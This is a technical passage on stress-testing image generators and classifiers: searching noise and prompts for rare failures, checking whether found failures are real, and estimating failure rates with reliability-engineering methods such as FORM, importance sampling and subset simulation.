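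Several papers report that a KL penalty helps. For models that generate motion, *EasyTune* reports that the penalty reduced overfitting and made the results more varied, but slightly lowered their quality. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) uses a penalty towards a fixed copy of the original model to reduce exploitation of the scorer, though a large penalty can slow learning. The method penalises high-scoring samples more strongly, to stop the model from drifting towards exploiting flaws in the scorer late in training. In a failure search, the high-scoring samples are the failures being sought, so the same rule would penalise them most.

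*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* provides the main evidence that the penalty only delays exploitation, since runs with and without it had similar faults when they reached similar scores. Adding a second score also delayed exploitation. When the model trained only on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right arrangement, backgrounds became plain or disappeared. Adding a human-preference score restored them, but with long enough training the model could still come to rely on shortcuts.

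Both sets of findings could be right under the formula from GARDO. A KL penalty can keep an exploit rare if the original model almost never produces it, because its p(x) is tiny. But an exploit that the model already produces now and then, such as a plain background, needs only a modest gain in score to become common.

An accurate KL penalty would suppress one kind of false finding, off-distribution artefacts, but would do little about the other, scorer errors such as the charcoal cat. If ordinary sampling produces a thousand charcoal cats for every real failure and the scorer rates them equally, the best distribution under the penalty keeps that ratio, whatever the value of β.

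Fine-tuning results may not apply to noise search, which doesn't change the weights. Shin and colleagues found that with a four-step generator, a standard fine-tuning method raised the target scores but substantially lowered ImageReward and the variety of the images. Learning a noise distribution for the unchanged generator preserved both better. A noise search is also much shorter than fine-tuning, and the evaluator stops it at the threshold t. If a penalty only slows the search, the run will reach t later with the same faults.

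*DeRaDiff* points out that the penalty weight is hard to choose in fine-tuning too. Jena and colleagues found that a weight of 10 worked well for SDXL but broke Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1. Each weight they tried took 32 GPU-hours on H100s. In noise search, an evaluator can try another weight without retraining.

### Where an output constraint helps

If the noise tests miss a shift in the noise, the picture may still have odd textures or washed-out colours, which an evaluator can treat as a warning. A genuine rare failure can look just as odd, so it is safer to measure how unusual each finding is and examine the strange ones than to penalise strangeness during the search.

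GARDO applies the KL penalty more selectively. It ranks each batch of images by the score being optimised and by two other scorers, then penalises only the images that the optimised score ranks much higher than the others do. In He and colleagues' experiments, penalising about 10% of the samples was enough to prevent exploitation. In a failure search, the other scorers must measure the same failure. GARDO's two measure beauty and human preference, so they would rank almost any ugly picture much lower than the failure score would, and the penalty would fall on real failures too.

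GARDO also occasionally replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, which lets the trained model move further from its starting point. An evaluator should keep the reference fixed, because the evaluation is about what the original generator produces.

Another option is to constrain only features that the failure doesn't involve. When searching for pictures with no cat, for example, the evaluator could penalise large changes in overall brightness, which would block one easy way to fool the classifier. The search would miss any failure that occurs only in very dark or very bright pictures, so it is worth running some searches without the constraint.

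When the generator serves as a simulator, the constraint has to cover the scene anyway, and the tester loses nothing if a penalty removes impossible scenes. The conflict returns if the penalty treats rare scenes as impossible, as it can in models of traffic. MIRA's reference would also be wrong here, because a crash should look different from the uneventful drive that the search started with. The penalty should instead compare each scene with what is possible in real scenes.

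## Checking whether the found failures are real

Constraints on the noise and the output reduce false findings but do not eliminate them, so an evaluator still has to check what a search returns. The most direct evidence on whether the failures found are real comes from SAGE, which Liu and colleagues tried on five image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, GLIDE, DeepFloyd and StyleGAN-XL.

### How SAGE scores and searches

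The noise search uses prompts of the form "A photo of a cat", so a failure is simply a picture that doesn't show the object. Several image models judge each picture, including an ordinary classifier, an object detector and a classifier that copes well with damaged images. If model i gives the object a probability Pᵢ, the failure score is

s(x) = Σ (1 − 2Pᵢ),

which is highest when every model is certain that the object is missing. Any of the cat categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counts as a cat, so a tabby is not a failure.

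Even this group of models made many scorer errors, because they relied heavily on texture and coped badly with big changes of style. Liu and colleagues therefore added a classifier trained on edge maps, line drawings that keep only the sharp boundaries in a photograph. A charcoal drawing of a cat has the outline of a real cat but not its texture. They ran 40 searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the edge classifier and 40 without. People confirmed 31 of the 40 failures found with it (77.5%) and 13 of the 40 found without it (32.5%). The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals (roughly 62–88% and 20–48%) don't overlap.

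SAGE also needs a way round the gradients that fade over many denoising steps. It keeps the starting noise z fixed and searches for a perturbation d, so that the generator receives z + d. During the search it also mixes d into the half-finished image about 20 steps before the end:

z_t ← 0.9 z_t + 0.1 d.

The gradient can then reach d through the last 20 steps alone. Strictly, this is the wrong gradient, since it measures how the score responds to d when d enters late. The error affects only the path the search takes, because SAGE removes the mixing before it generates the final picture. That picture is exactly what the unmodified generator makes from z + d.

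The mixing had little effect on the images. The classifier's top category differed in 0.02% of 256,000 pairs of images made with and without it. The position of the mixing also mattered little. People confirmed between 69% and 78% of the runs at each of six positions, with 100 searches per position. But with the mixing 40 steps from the end, the gradient had begun to fade, and the success rate as judged by the scorer fell from 100% to 86%.

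Each search step changes every number in d by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The amount is 0.05 times a random factor between 0 and 1, which helps the search escape local peaks. A run has at most 500 steps, and every number in d must stay between −1 and 1.

That bound is much looser than it looks. For a noise vector of 16,384 numbers, a perturbation at the limit has length 128, as long as the noise vector itself. One full-size step has length 6.4, which is far enough to reach a one-in-a-million failure region from most ordinary draws. SAGE's claim to find reachable failures therefore depends on the tests it runs afterwards.

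### What people confirmed

Liu and colleagues chose 20 common objects, such as cats, trains and laptops, and repeated each experiment 512 times. Seven graduate students rated the pictures from 1 (unrelated to the prompt) to 5 (a precise match), with three students rating each picture. An average below 3 counted as a failure. For 76% of the pictures, the three scores were identical or one differed from the other two by a single point.

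| Generator | Search | Scorer reports a failure | People confirm it | Unlikely noise, among successful finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Standard gradient attack | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd | Standard gradient attack | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 100% | 88.9% | 8.6% |
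| StyleGAN-XL | SAGE | 100% | 85.0% | 7.4% |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, about 70% of SAGE's runs produced a failure that people confirmed, from noise that passed the tests, compared with 3% for the standard attack. SAGE's scorer counted every run as a success, so its success rate can't be used to measure quality. Even with the edge classifier, about one finding in five was a scorer error.

### Distorted pictures and missing objects

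SAGE found two kinds of failures in noise space. Some images are badly distorted, while others look natural but show only the background that usually goes with the object.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the distorted pictures were isolated cases by starting from a failing noise vector and gradually widening the range allowed for each of its numbers. They stopped when the failure disappeared or the noise no longer passed for Gaussian. Samples from within these ranges produced similar distortions, with other prompts too. The fault therefore seems to lie in how the image network handles that noise rather than in how it processes the prompt.

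They also argue that such failures have a meaningful chance of occurring, because a box has a probability above zero. That doesn't follow, because in so many dimensions the probability can be tiny. A box that covers 99% of the Gaussian range for each of 16,384 numbers has a probability of about 10^−71. The real failure region needn't be box-shaped, so it could be far more probable than any box that fits inside it. The box therefore shows that the failure region has some width, but not how often a user would meet the failure. Their observation that random sampling also produces distorted pictures is better evidence, though they give no rate.

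For missing objects, they did measure a rate. They ran SAGE on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ranked the categories by how quickly the search succeeded, and picked five common ones from among the fastest: umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp. They then generated 5,000 random images for each.

| Generator | Searches that succeed, by the scorer | Normalised size of the failure region | Failure rate under random sampling |
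|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.0% | 0.024 | 2.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41.5% | 0.037 | 9.2% |
| GLIDE | 96.5% | 0.060 | 50.5% |

The last column is the study's strongest evidence that the search leads to failures users would see, because those pictures came from unaltered noise. The evidence linking region size to the failure rate is weaker, since two unrelated measurements would rank three generators in the same order one time in six by chance. From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to GLIDE, the region size grows 2.5-fold while the failure rate grows 19-fold, so region size can't be used as a substitute for the failure rate. The categories tested were also the brittle ones, and a typical object would fail less often.

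### What the noise tests leave open

Liu and colleagues call a noise vector an outlier if its mean is beyond 0.05, its variance is above 1.05, or it fails the Shapiro–Wilk test with a p-value below 0.05. The Shapiro–Wilk test sorts the vector's values and compares them with the sorted values expected from a Gaussian. Sorting discards their positions, so the test, like norm tests, can't detect patterns across the image.

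SAGE's steps make this worse. Each step shifts every number by the same amount, with signs that follow the gradient. If those signs look random, simple noise tests are worst at detecting this pattern, and only the variance limit would eventually detect it. A shift of size δ on every number raises the variance by δ², so the limit allows δ² up to 0.05. Over 16,384 numbers, that allows a total shift of 28.6 units. An ordinary draw extends that far in a given direction about once in 10^180 draws.

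The tests can also reject genuine Gaussian noise. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, the Shapiro–Wilk test rejects about 5% of such draws, so 5% is the baseline for SAGE's rejection rate of 12.7% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. By that standard SAGE's noise looks only slightly unusual, but neither figure measures how rare the failures are.

### Prompts that fail with ordinary noise

Searching for a bad prompt avoids the problem, because the evaluator can test the prompt with as many fresh noise vectors as necessary. Words are discrete, however, so there is no gradient from one word to the next. SAGE works instead with embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the text encoder:

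1. Ask a language model for at least 100 words that could come next in the prompt.
2. Append two adjustable embeddings to the prompt and move them up the gradient of the failure score, keeping the first of them close to one of the suggested words.
3. Add the suggested word closest to the first embedding, discard the other embedding, and go back to step 1, for up to ten words.

The extra embedding helps because a word may do no harm itself but make it easier for the next word to cause a failure.

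Liu and colleagues generated 100 random pictures for each finished prompt from their search method, SAGE, and counted a search as successful if at least 10% of the pictures failed. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed that 59.8% of SAGE's searches were successful, and the prompts produced failures in 67.5% of random pictures on average. A simpler search, which tried every suggested word and kept the worst, succeeded 6.4% of the time. On DeepFloyd, SAGE succeeded in 52.1% of searches.

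The prompts are ones that users might type. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually works in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but when "fighting" replaces "and", 97% of the pictures contain no cat. The model apparently treats "fighting fish" as the name of a fish. Prompts for a cat "chasing" dogs fail 66% of the time, and prompts for a cat "playing with" dogs fail 29% of the time.

People also found failures that the classifiers missed. An object classifier is the wrong tool for scoring images when the prompt specifies who is doing what. For example, when prompted for a cat drawing a flower, Stable Diffusion 2.1 tends to produce a drawing of a cat and a flower. In one set of these pictures, the classifiers flagged 6% as failures and people flagged 95%.

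DeepFloyd, which encodes prompts with a large language model, confused nouns and verbs in this way far less often than Stable Diffusion 2.1 (26.5% of pictures against 90.4%). Its advantage was much smaller on prompts that describe actions (50.1% against 66.3%). All five generators date from 2021 to 2023, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

SAGE can also leave out the language model and append a single embedding that matches no word. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 87.5% of these searches succeeded, meaning that at least 80% of random pictures failed. Some of these embeddings replaced the requested object with another for many prompts, and some produced weapons or nudity.

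Liu and colleagues point out that the altered prompt stays close to the original as measured by CLIP, a network that compares texts and images. One altered cat prompt had a similarity of 0.742 to the original and 0.546 to "A photo of a car", yet it always produced a car. These failures matter where users can feed their own embeddings to the model. For a service that accepts only text, they are off-distribution artefacts despite the CLIP similarity, because nobody can type an embedding that matches no word.

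### When the generated pictures test a classifier

Many software testers use generators to make difficult pictures for an image classifier. A failure found this way is real only if the classifier is wrong, which requires that a person can recognise the picture and still sees the intended object in it. Testers often assume that the intended object is still there, because they start from a picture of known content and change it slightly.

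Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested that assumption with 220 crowdsourced participants. Starting from the digit 5 or a pizza, five tools produced pictures that a classifier mislabelled. Two of the tools, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, work inside a generative model, while DLFuzz adds noise to pixels. Two participants labelled each picture or marked it as outside the domain.

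| Tool | Handwritten digits: recognisable, of which unchanged | House numbers: recognisable, of which unchanged | Pizza: recognisable, of which unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |

Sinvad's house numbers looked realistic but showed the wrong digit. The easiest way to make a classifier answer "1" is to draw a 1, and a generator that can draw every digit can gradually change a 5 into a 1. The classifier is then correct to answer "1", and the tester's label of "5" is wrong. Only about 8% of these pictures were both recognisable and truly misclassified. Pixel noise can't turn one handwritten digit into another so easily, which is why DLFuzz did better there.

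The pizza results are based on very few pictures. Each tool made 20, and the two assessors agreed on only ten of Sinvad's, so its 60% is six of those ten.

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each learns to compress and reconstruct the classifier's training images, then rejects pictures that it reconstructs badly. The validators agreed with human judgments 78% of the time. They accepted all the pizza pictures, including four from Sinvad that people had rejected as incoherent patchworks. They also rejected nearly all the black-and-white house numbers from another tool, although people recognised 61% of them. Likelihood tests have a similar weakness because they also respond more to local texture than to content.

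Better generators make more of the found failures real, but not all of them. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* describes HyNeA, a tool that attaches a second network to a diffusion model and trains that network afresh for each picture until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. HyNeA changed the classifier's answer every time, and people said the original object was still there in 78.7% of judgements. That share was 28.7% for Mimicry, an earlier tool that mixes the codes of two GAN images, and 46.3% for GIFTbench, another earlier tool, which adds noise to a diffusion model's starting noise and recombines the results.

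The comparison had only 20 valid survey responses, and the raters' agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.336, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Each of the two survey versions showed one picture per tool and category, so HyNeA and Mimicry were each judged on 20 pictures and GIFTbench on four. The GIFTbench paper, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), used a panel of 364 people, with two assessors for each picture.

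A simpler way to get recognisable pictures is to pull the generator's internal code w towards its average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where ψ = 1 changes nothing and a smaller ψ gives more conventional pictures. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried this with 25 targets per setting. With ψ = 0.6, people accepted 20 of 25 handwritten digits instead of 11, and 17 of 25 small colour photographs instead of 13. The second difference could easily be chance. The accepted digits also became less varied, with the average perceptual distance between them falling from 0.194 to 0.152. A classifier tester may be happy with that trade. Someone testing the generator itself should avoid it, unless the product applies the same setting, because users would otherwise receive pictures from the full range of codes.

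Some studies replace human review with automatic measures. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) steers Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards images that combine the intended object with features of another class. It judges realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and by whether the images also fool other classifiers. FID uses a neural network's features to compare a set of images with a set of real photographs.

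Both measures can be misleading. When the attack on one classifier could target an easy wrong label, a second classifier gave the same wrong label to 53.1% of the pictures and a third to 31.0%. The classifiers may share a weakness, or the pictures may really contain the object that the wrong label names. Collins and colleagues found that stronger steering sometimes added that object, so they chose a mild setting. Yet the strongest setting they tried had the best FID against ordinary photographs, so FID did not detect the change in content.

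Even before any attack, a standard classifier recognised the intended object in only 73.1% of Stable Diffusion pictures. Some of the other pictures must have been misclassified, but in others the generator may have drawn the wrong thing, and the automatic measures can't separate the two cases.

If several classifiers detect no cat in a picture that was meant to show one, the generator has probably failed. When a classifier is being tested, however, agreement is a reason to doubt the failure. If several classifiers label a picture of a tiger as toilet paper, the tester should check whether there is toilet paper in it, because the label may be correct.

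### The order of checks

An evaluator can start with human review, because it removes the most false findings. In the standard attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it would have removed about four in five of the failures that the scorer reported. Reviewers should see the reported failures mixed with ordinary outputs, without knowing which are which. Asking them what a picture shows is better than asking whether it contains a cat, since a leading question can make people see one. Pictures that reviewers disagree about should be categorized separately. Review rules out scorer errors, but a reviewer can't tell from a picture whether its noise was reachable.

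The evaluator then uses the reviewed pictures to choose a held-out scorer, which the later checks need because they produce thousands of images. The evaluator runs several candidates on the reviewed finds and the ordinary outputs, and keeps the one that agrees best with people. A held-out scorer rules out errors peculiar to the search's scorer but not errors that both share, so it should be a different kind of scorer. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a particular wrong class, they got distorted pictures that meant nothing to people but that both a standard and a robust classifier labelled with confidence. Both classified one of these pictures, a white texture with black spots, as a Dalmatian.

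Noise tests come next because they take almost no computing time. They should include the power spectrum in the original order and the comparison with an independent run's direction. These tests rule out noise with a recognisable pattern, but each also flags some genuine random draws. Five tests that each flag 1% of these draws will together flag up to 5%, so one failed test is a reason to look more closely, not proof of an artefact.

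Fresh draws near the find can reveal problems that the noise tests miss. Simply adding noise to z would make the vector too long, so the evaluator should blend it with a new Gaussian draw ξ:

z′ = √(1 − ε²) z + ε ξ.

Each number in z′ then has variance (1 − ε²) + ε² = 1, so if z is an ordinary draw, z′ is one too. Setting ε = 0 leaves the noise unchanged, and ε = 1 replaces it completely. The evaluator makes a few hundred pictures at several values of ε and counts how many still fail.

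In the earlier example, the generator fails whenever u·z exceeds 4.75. A typical failure might have u·z = 4.8, while a search that overshoots may reach 20.

| ε | Still fails, starting from u·z = 4.8 | Still fails, starting from u·z = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 12% | nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | one in a million | one in a million |

A real but rare failure appears less often as ε grows. If a failure appears in almost every blend at ε = 0.8 but never in thousands of completely new draws (ε = 1), the search has probably overshot, even if the noise it found passed every test. The evaluator can rerun the search with a shorter step to look for a failure closer to the boundary. A failure that disappears at ε = 0.01 is an isolated point that hardly any user would hit. Real failure regions are curved, so the percentages will differ, but comparing moderate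 ε with ε = 1 still helps.

After that, the evaluator should generate the picture again from the saved noise, using the product's sampler, number of steps and numerical precision. Searches often take shortcuts to fit in memory. For instance, the standard attack in the SAGE study ran at 16-bit precision. Rounding 16,384 noise values to 16 bits moves the noise vector by less than 0.05 units, but more rounding happens inside the network. A failure that disappears with the product's settings came from the search's settings. If the failure remains, trying a different sampler helps to locate the fault. The fault is probably in the network if the failure appears with several samplers. A failure that appears only with the product's sampler is still real, because that is the sampler its users have.

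The most convincing check is to reproduce the failure by random sampling. The evaluator keeps the prompt, draws new noise each time, and uses the held-out scorer to flag suspicious pictures. People must then inspect the flagged pictures, because when failures are rare, most flags can be false. If the scorer wrongly flags one good picture in 1,000 and the true failure rate is one in 10,000, it will flag about ten good pictures for every real failure. A confirmed failure of the same kind rules out an off-distribution artefact, because the new noise was drawn at random. If 30,000 random pictures contain no such failure, it may still be real at a rate of up to about one in 10,000, and the evaluator needs a way to estimate the rate without waiting for the failure to appear.

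## Estimating how often the failure occurs

An evaluator can't infer the failure rate p from a single found failure, even one that every check has confirmed. Suppose again that the generator fails whenever u·z exceeds b. From a typical starting draw, a search with steps of 0.36 reaches the failure region in about 14 steps if b is 4.75 and in 17 if b is 6, although the failure rate is a thousand times lower in the second case.

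The share of searches that succeed also doesn't measure how often the model fails. It depends on the step size, the step limit and the scorer, and in the flat example every run succeeds given enough steps. SAGE's scorer detected a failure in every run on both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and GLIDE, although GLIDE failed far more often under random sampling.

Plain sampling does measure p, but measuring a rate takes many more draws than seeing one failure. If k of N random draws fail, the estimate is k/N, and its standard deviation as a fraction of p is

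√( (1 − p) / (Np) ).

Estimating a failure rate p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p images. If p is one in a million, that is 100 million images, or more than three years at one image a second.

### The first-order method

Structural engineers have the same problem with buildings and bridges, which are supposed to collapse very rarely. Their first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces sampling with a search for the failure point nearest the origin. If that point lies at distance b, the estimate is

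p ≈ Φ(−b),

where Φ(−b) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds b.

The formula treats the boundary of the failure region as flat and at right angles to the line from the origin to the nearest point. A vector z then fails exactly when u·z > b, where u is the direction of that line and b is its length. With b = 4.75, as in the flat example, the estimate is about one in a million. The point 4.75u, where the density is very high, is useful for making this estimate.

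Gradients make the nearest point easy to look for. Writing f(z) for the failure score of G(z, c), the evaluator repeats

z ← [ t − f(z) + ∇f(z)·z ] ∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖².

Each round approximates the score by a straight slope, then jumps to the point nearest the origin where that slope reaches the threshold t.

If the boundary is flat, FORM is exact in any number of dimensions. In high dimensions, however, a curve too slight to notice can ruin it. Suppose the boundary bends away from the origin like a sphere of radius 10,000, so that a vector fails only when

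u·z > 4.75 + ‖z_rest‖² / 20,000,

where z_rest is the part of z at right angles to u. For a noise vector of 16,384 numbers, ‖z_rest‖² is always close to 16,383, so the real threshold is about 5.57 and the failure rate is 1.3 in 100 million. If the boundary bends the other way by the same amount, the threshold is 3.93 and the rate is about 4 in 100,000. The nearest failure point is at 4.75 in both cases, so FORM gives one in a million for both.

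FORM is also inaccurate when there are several failure regions, because it counts only the nearest one. If the generator failed whenever any of its 16,384 noise numbers exceeded 4.75, the failure rate would be 1.7%, but FORM would estimate it as one in a million.

Engineers disagree about how much this matters. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, call the method inapplicable to systems with very many random inputs. Alibrandi, Alani and Koh (2015), in *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis*, say that the method may work well in many such problems but doesn't indicate how accurate its estimate is. The examples above fit the second view, because adding dimensions doesn't make the estimate less accurate unless the boundary curves or splits.

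FORM faces a more basic objection when applied to image generators, because the nearest failure point lies far inside the shell of ordinary noise, where the network has had no training. For example, Tang and colleagues got an unrecognisable picture from the all-zero vector. A scorer that checks for a cat would flag that picture as a failure, so b would be zero and FORM would estimate a failure rate of one half.

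A related method called line sampling avoids the empty middle. The evaluator takes an ordinary draw, varies only its component along u, and finds the value h at which the picture starts to fail. Averaging Φ(−h) over many draws gives p if each line enters the failure region once and stays inside. In the curved example, h would be about 5.57, so even one line would give nearly the right answer.

### Importance sampling

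Importance sampling draws noise from a distribution q that fails often, then corrects for having done so. Let φ be the density of ordinary noise and 1_F(z) equal 1 if z fails and 0 otherwise. Then

p = ∫ 1_F(z) φ(z) dz = ∫ 1_F(z) [ φ(z)/q(z) ] q(z) dz.

The evaluator draws N noise vectors from q, gives each vector that causes a failure the weight w = φ(z)/q(z), where φ is the density of ordinary noise, gives the others a weight of zero, and averages the weights. The average is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability p for any q that can produce every failing vector. Beck and Zuev show that the best q is ordinary noise restricted to the failing vectors, because every weight then equals p and one draw would be enough. The evaluator can't use this q directly, because computing the weight would require knowing p.

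In the flat example, a good substitute is ordinary noise shifted by bu. The weight becomes

w = e^(b²/2 − b u·z).

With b = 4.75, about half the draws fail. A draw on the boundary has a weight of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and one a full unit further along u has a weight of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Their variance sets the number of draws needed. As a fraction of p², the variance of a single draw is

e^(b²) Φ(−2b) / Φ(−b)² − 1 ≈ 5.4.

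A relative error of 10% therefore takes 5.4/0.1², or about 540 draws, compared with about 100 million by plain sampling. The saving depends on knowing the shape of the boundary. Barbato, Gu and Conte (2010) likewise say that importance sampling can be extremely efficient for structures when it uses this knowledge.

To centre q, the evaluator needs only the shift that causes the failure. One way to estimate it is to average the displacement from start to finish over several search runs that end in the same kind of failure. The failing noise vector has a length of about 128, nearly all of it ordinary noise unrelated to the failure. If q were centred on that whole vector, new draws would have a length of about 181 and weights near e^(−8192), so the estimate would be practically zero.

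The estimated direction must also be accurate. If its cosine with the true direction is 0.9, a shift of 4.75 requires about 55,000 draws instead of 540. If the cosine is 0.5, it requires about 300 billion, far more than plain sampling. Au and Beck, in *Important sampling in high dimensions*, treat applying the method to many uncertain inputs as a fundamental problem. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, use the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussian space to study such difficulties.

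### Regions the search missed

Suppose the generator has another failure region, at right angles to u, with a rate of 10 in a million, so the true total failure rate is 11 in a million. The search has found only the region along u, so the evaluator shifts the noise towards it and takes 540 draws.

The shift doesn't make the other failure more likely, so the chance that any of the 540 draws shows it is about 0.5%. If none does, the evaluator reports a failure rate of one in a million with an error of about 10%, when the true rate is 11 times higher. The error bar doesn't reflect the missed failure because it is calculated from the same draws.

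The estimator is still correct on average, but that doesn't help here because most of the missing probability belongs to vectors with ordinary values of u·z, below 1. The shifted distribution produces a failure of that kind less than once in a billion draws. If one appeared, its huge weight would dominate the estimate.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of estimator will often give too low a rate when the sample is limited. They suggest also running plain sampling and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures, which at worst doubles the work. Plain sampling also limits how common any failures the evaluator missed can be. If 30,000 ordinary images contain no failures, the rule of 3 puts the total failure rate below about one in 10,000. The evaluator can then report that the known failure occurs about once in a million draws and all failures together less than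 once in 10,000. That range is wide, but reporting only one in a million with a 10% error would overstate how precisely the total rate is known.

### Subset simulation

Another approach reaches the failure region in stages and doesn't require a direction. Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, concluded that methods that work well in a few dimensions may become impractical in high dimensions, but that some forms of random simulation still work there. Subset simulation, a staged method that engineers developed for tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes, has become a standard choice. *Bayesian subset simulation* traces the idea to an older technique called multilevel splitting.

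*Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) explains that subset simulation is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, because it moves a population of samples through a series of distributions.

A one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten events. If F₁ contains F₂, F₂ contains F₃, and so on down to the failure region F, then

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_L).

With the failure score as the guide, the procedure is as follows:

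1. Draw 1,000 ordinary noise vectors, generate the pictures and score them.
2. Set an intermediate threshold that the top 100 exceed.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 vectors, keeping only changes that stay above the threshold, until there are 1,000 vectors again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new vectors until at least 100 of them exceed the real threshold t.
5. If this took L intermediate thresholds and k of the last 1,000 vectors fail, estimate p as 0.1^L × k/1,000.

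Step 3 must produce ordinary noise restricted to the current region, or the estimate will be wrong. The evaluator can do this by blending each vector with a new Gaussian draw, as in the earlier check on found failures, but must count the old vector again whenever the new one falls outside the region. The standard version changes each number in the vector separately. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) recommends a step size at which 30% to 50% of changes are accepted, because smaller steps give near-copies and larger ones mostly fall below the threshold.

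In Zuev's two-dimensional example, the method estimated a failure rate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰ from 9,100 samples, when the true rate was 10⁻¹⁰. In a second example, the sum of 1,000 Gaussian numbers, it stayed accurate at failure rates below 10⁻⁵, where plain sampling with the same number of draws became unreliable. Both examples have a single flat boundary, so they don't test the method on curved boundaries or separate failure regions.

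In Beck and Zuev's formula for the error of subset simulation, the number of samples grows with the square of ln(1/p). The table uses this formula with their typical constants and compares the result with the flat example.

| Failure rate | Plain sampling | Subset simulation | Importance sampling, exact direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 350 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 130,000 | 540 |
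| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 290,000 | 690 |

*Draws needed for a relative error of 10%.*

Generating 130,000 images at one image a second takes a day and a half. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, subset simulation saves so little time that plain sampling is the better choice.

Subset simulation can miss regions too. Suppose distorted cats develop gradually from slightly odd ones, while pictures with no cat appear suddenly among pictures that score as perfectly good. Step 2 keeps the odd cats and discards the good ones, so the pictures with no cat may never appear. Repeating the whole procedure from new draws can reveal the gap if the estimates disagree, but not if every repeat misses the same region. The method also needs a graded score to set its intermediate thresholds, so Uesato and colleagues ruled it out for their humanoid.

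### Gradient-guided sampling

Subset simulation changes the noise without using gradients. An evaluator with a differentiable scorer can use them here too, provided the aim is to sample failures in their natural proportions rather than to maximize the score.

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, sample conditions with a probability proportional to their ordinary density times e^J, where J is the cost of the outcome. With a failure score s and a weight λ, the target for a noise vector is φ(z) e^(λs), and each step proposes

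z′ = z + τ( λ∇s − z ) + √(2τ) ξ,

where τ is the step size and ξ is new Gaussian noise. An acceptance test then corrects the errors that a finite step introduces. The −z term alone would pull the vector towards the all-zero point, but the added noise balances it and keeps z on the shell. In the flat example with s = u·z, the target is exactly ordinary noise shifted by λu, so λ = 4.75 gives the distribution that worked so well for importance sampling.

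Dawson and Fan used the method on simulated drone swarms, power grids and search teams, alternating between finding failures and changing the design to prevent them. They then tested each design on 100,000 random cases. For the drones and the power grid, ordinary gradient search found no failures in the final design, but the random cases contained a long tail of them. Sampling, with or without gradients, found failures that accurately predicted the worst cases. Gradients mainly reduced the number of rounds, often by more than half, but each round took two to three times as long.

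Dawson and Fan's convergence proof doesn't cover separate failure regions when the noise is standard Gaussian. It requires the curvature of the cost to be smaller than that of the log-density, which leaves the target with a single peak. They warn that chains can move slowly between separate regions. They run many chains from different starting points and can raise λ gradually, which helps but can't ensure that the chains reach every region.

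The samples also don't give a failure rate on their own, and Dawson and Fan don't calculate one. An evaluator can get it from

p = Z × E[ 1_F(z) e^(−λs) ],

where the expectation is over the guided samples and Z is the average of e^(λs) over ordinary noise. Estimating Z directly is as hard as estimating p, because rare high scores dominate the average. Raising λ in small stages solves this, since each stage requires only the average of e^(Δλ·s) over the previous stage's samples, where Δλ is the increase. The product of these averages is Z.

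### Learning where failures lie

Another option is to train a model to recognise or produce failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor, f(x), on earlier agents to estimate the chance of failure from starting condition x. To find failures, they drew many starting conditions and tried the one with the highest prediction. In the median case, this took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for a simulated racing car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid.

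To estimate the failure rate, they accepted each random starting condition x with probability √f(x), ran the agent, and reweighted the failures by importance sampling. They used the square root because chance also affects what happens after the start. Getting within a factor of 3 of the true rate with 95% confidence took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, reductions of about 14 and 34 times. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, which took a median of only 33 episodes for the humanoid, because estimation needs every important kind of failure in its proper proportion, while a search can stop at the easiest one to find.

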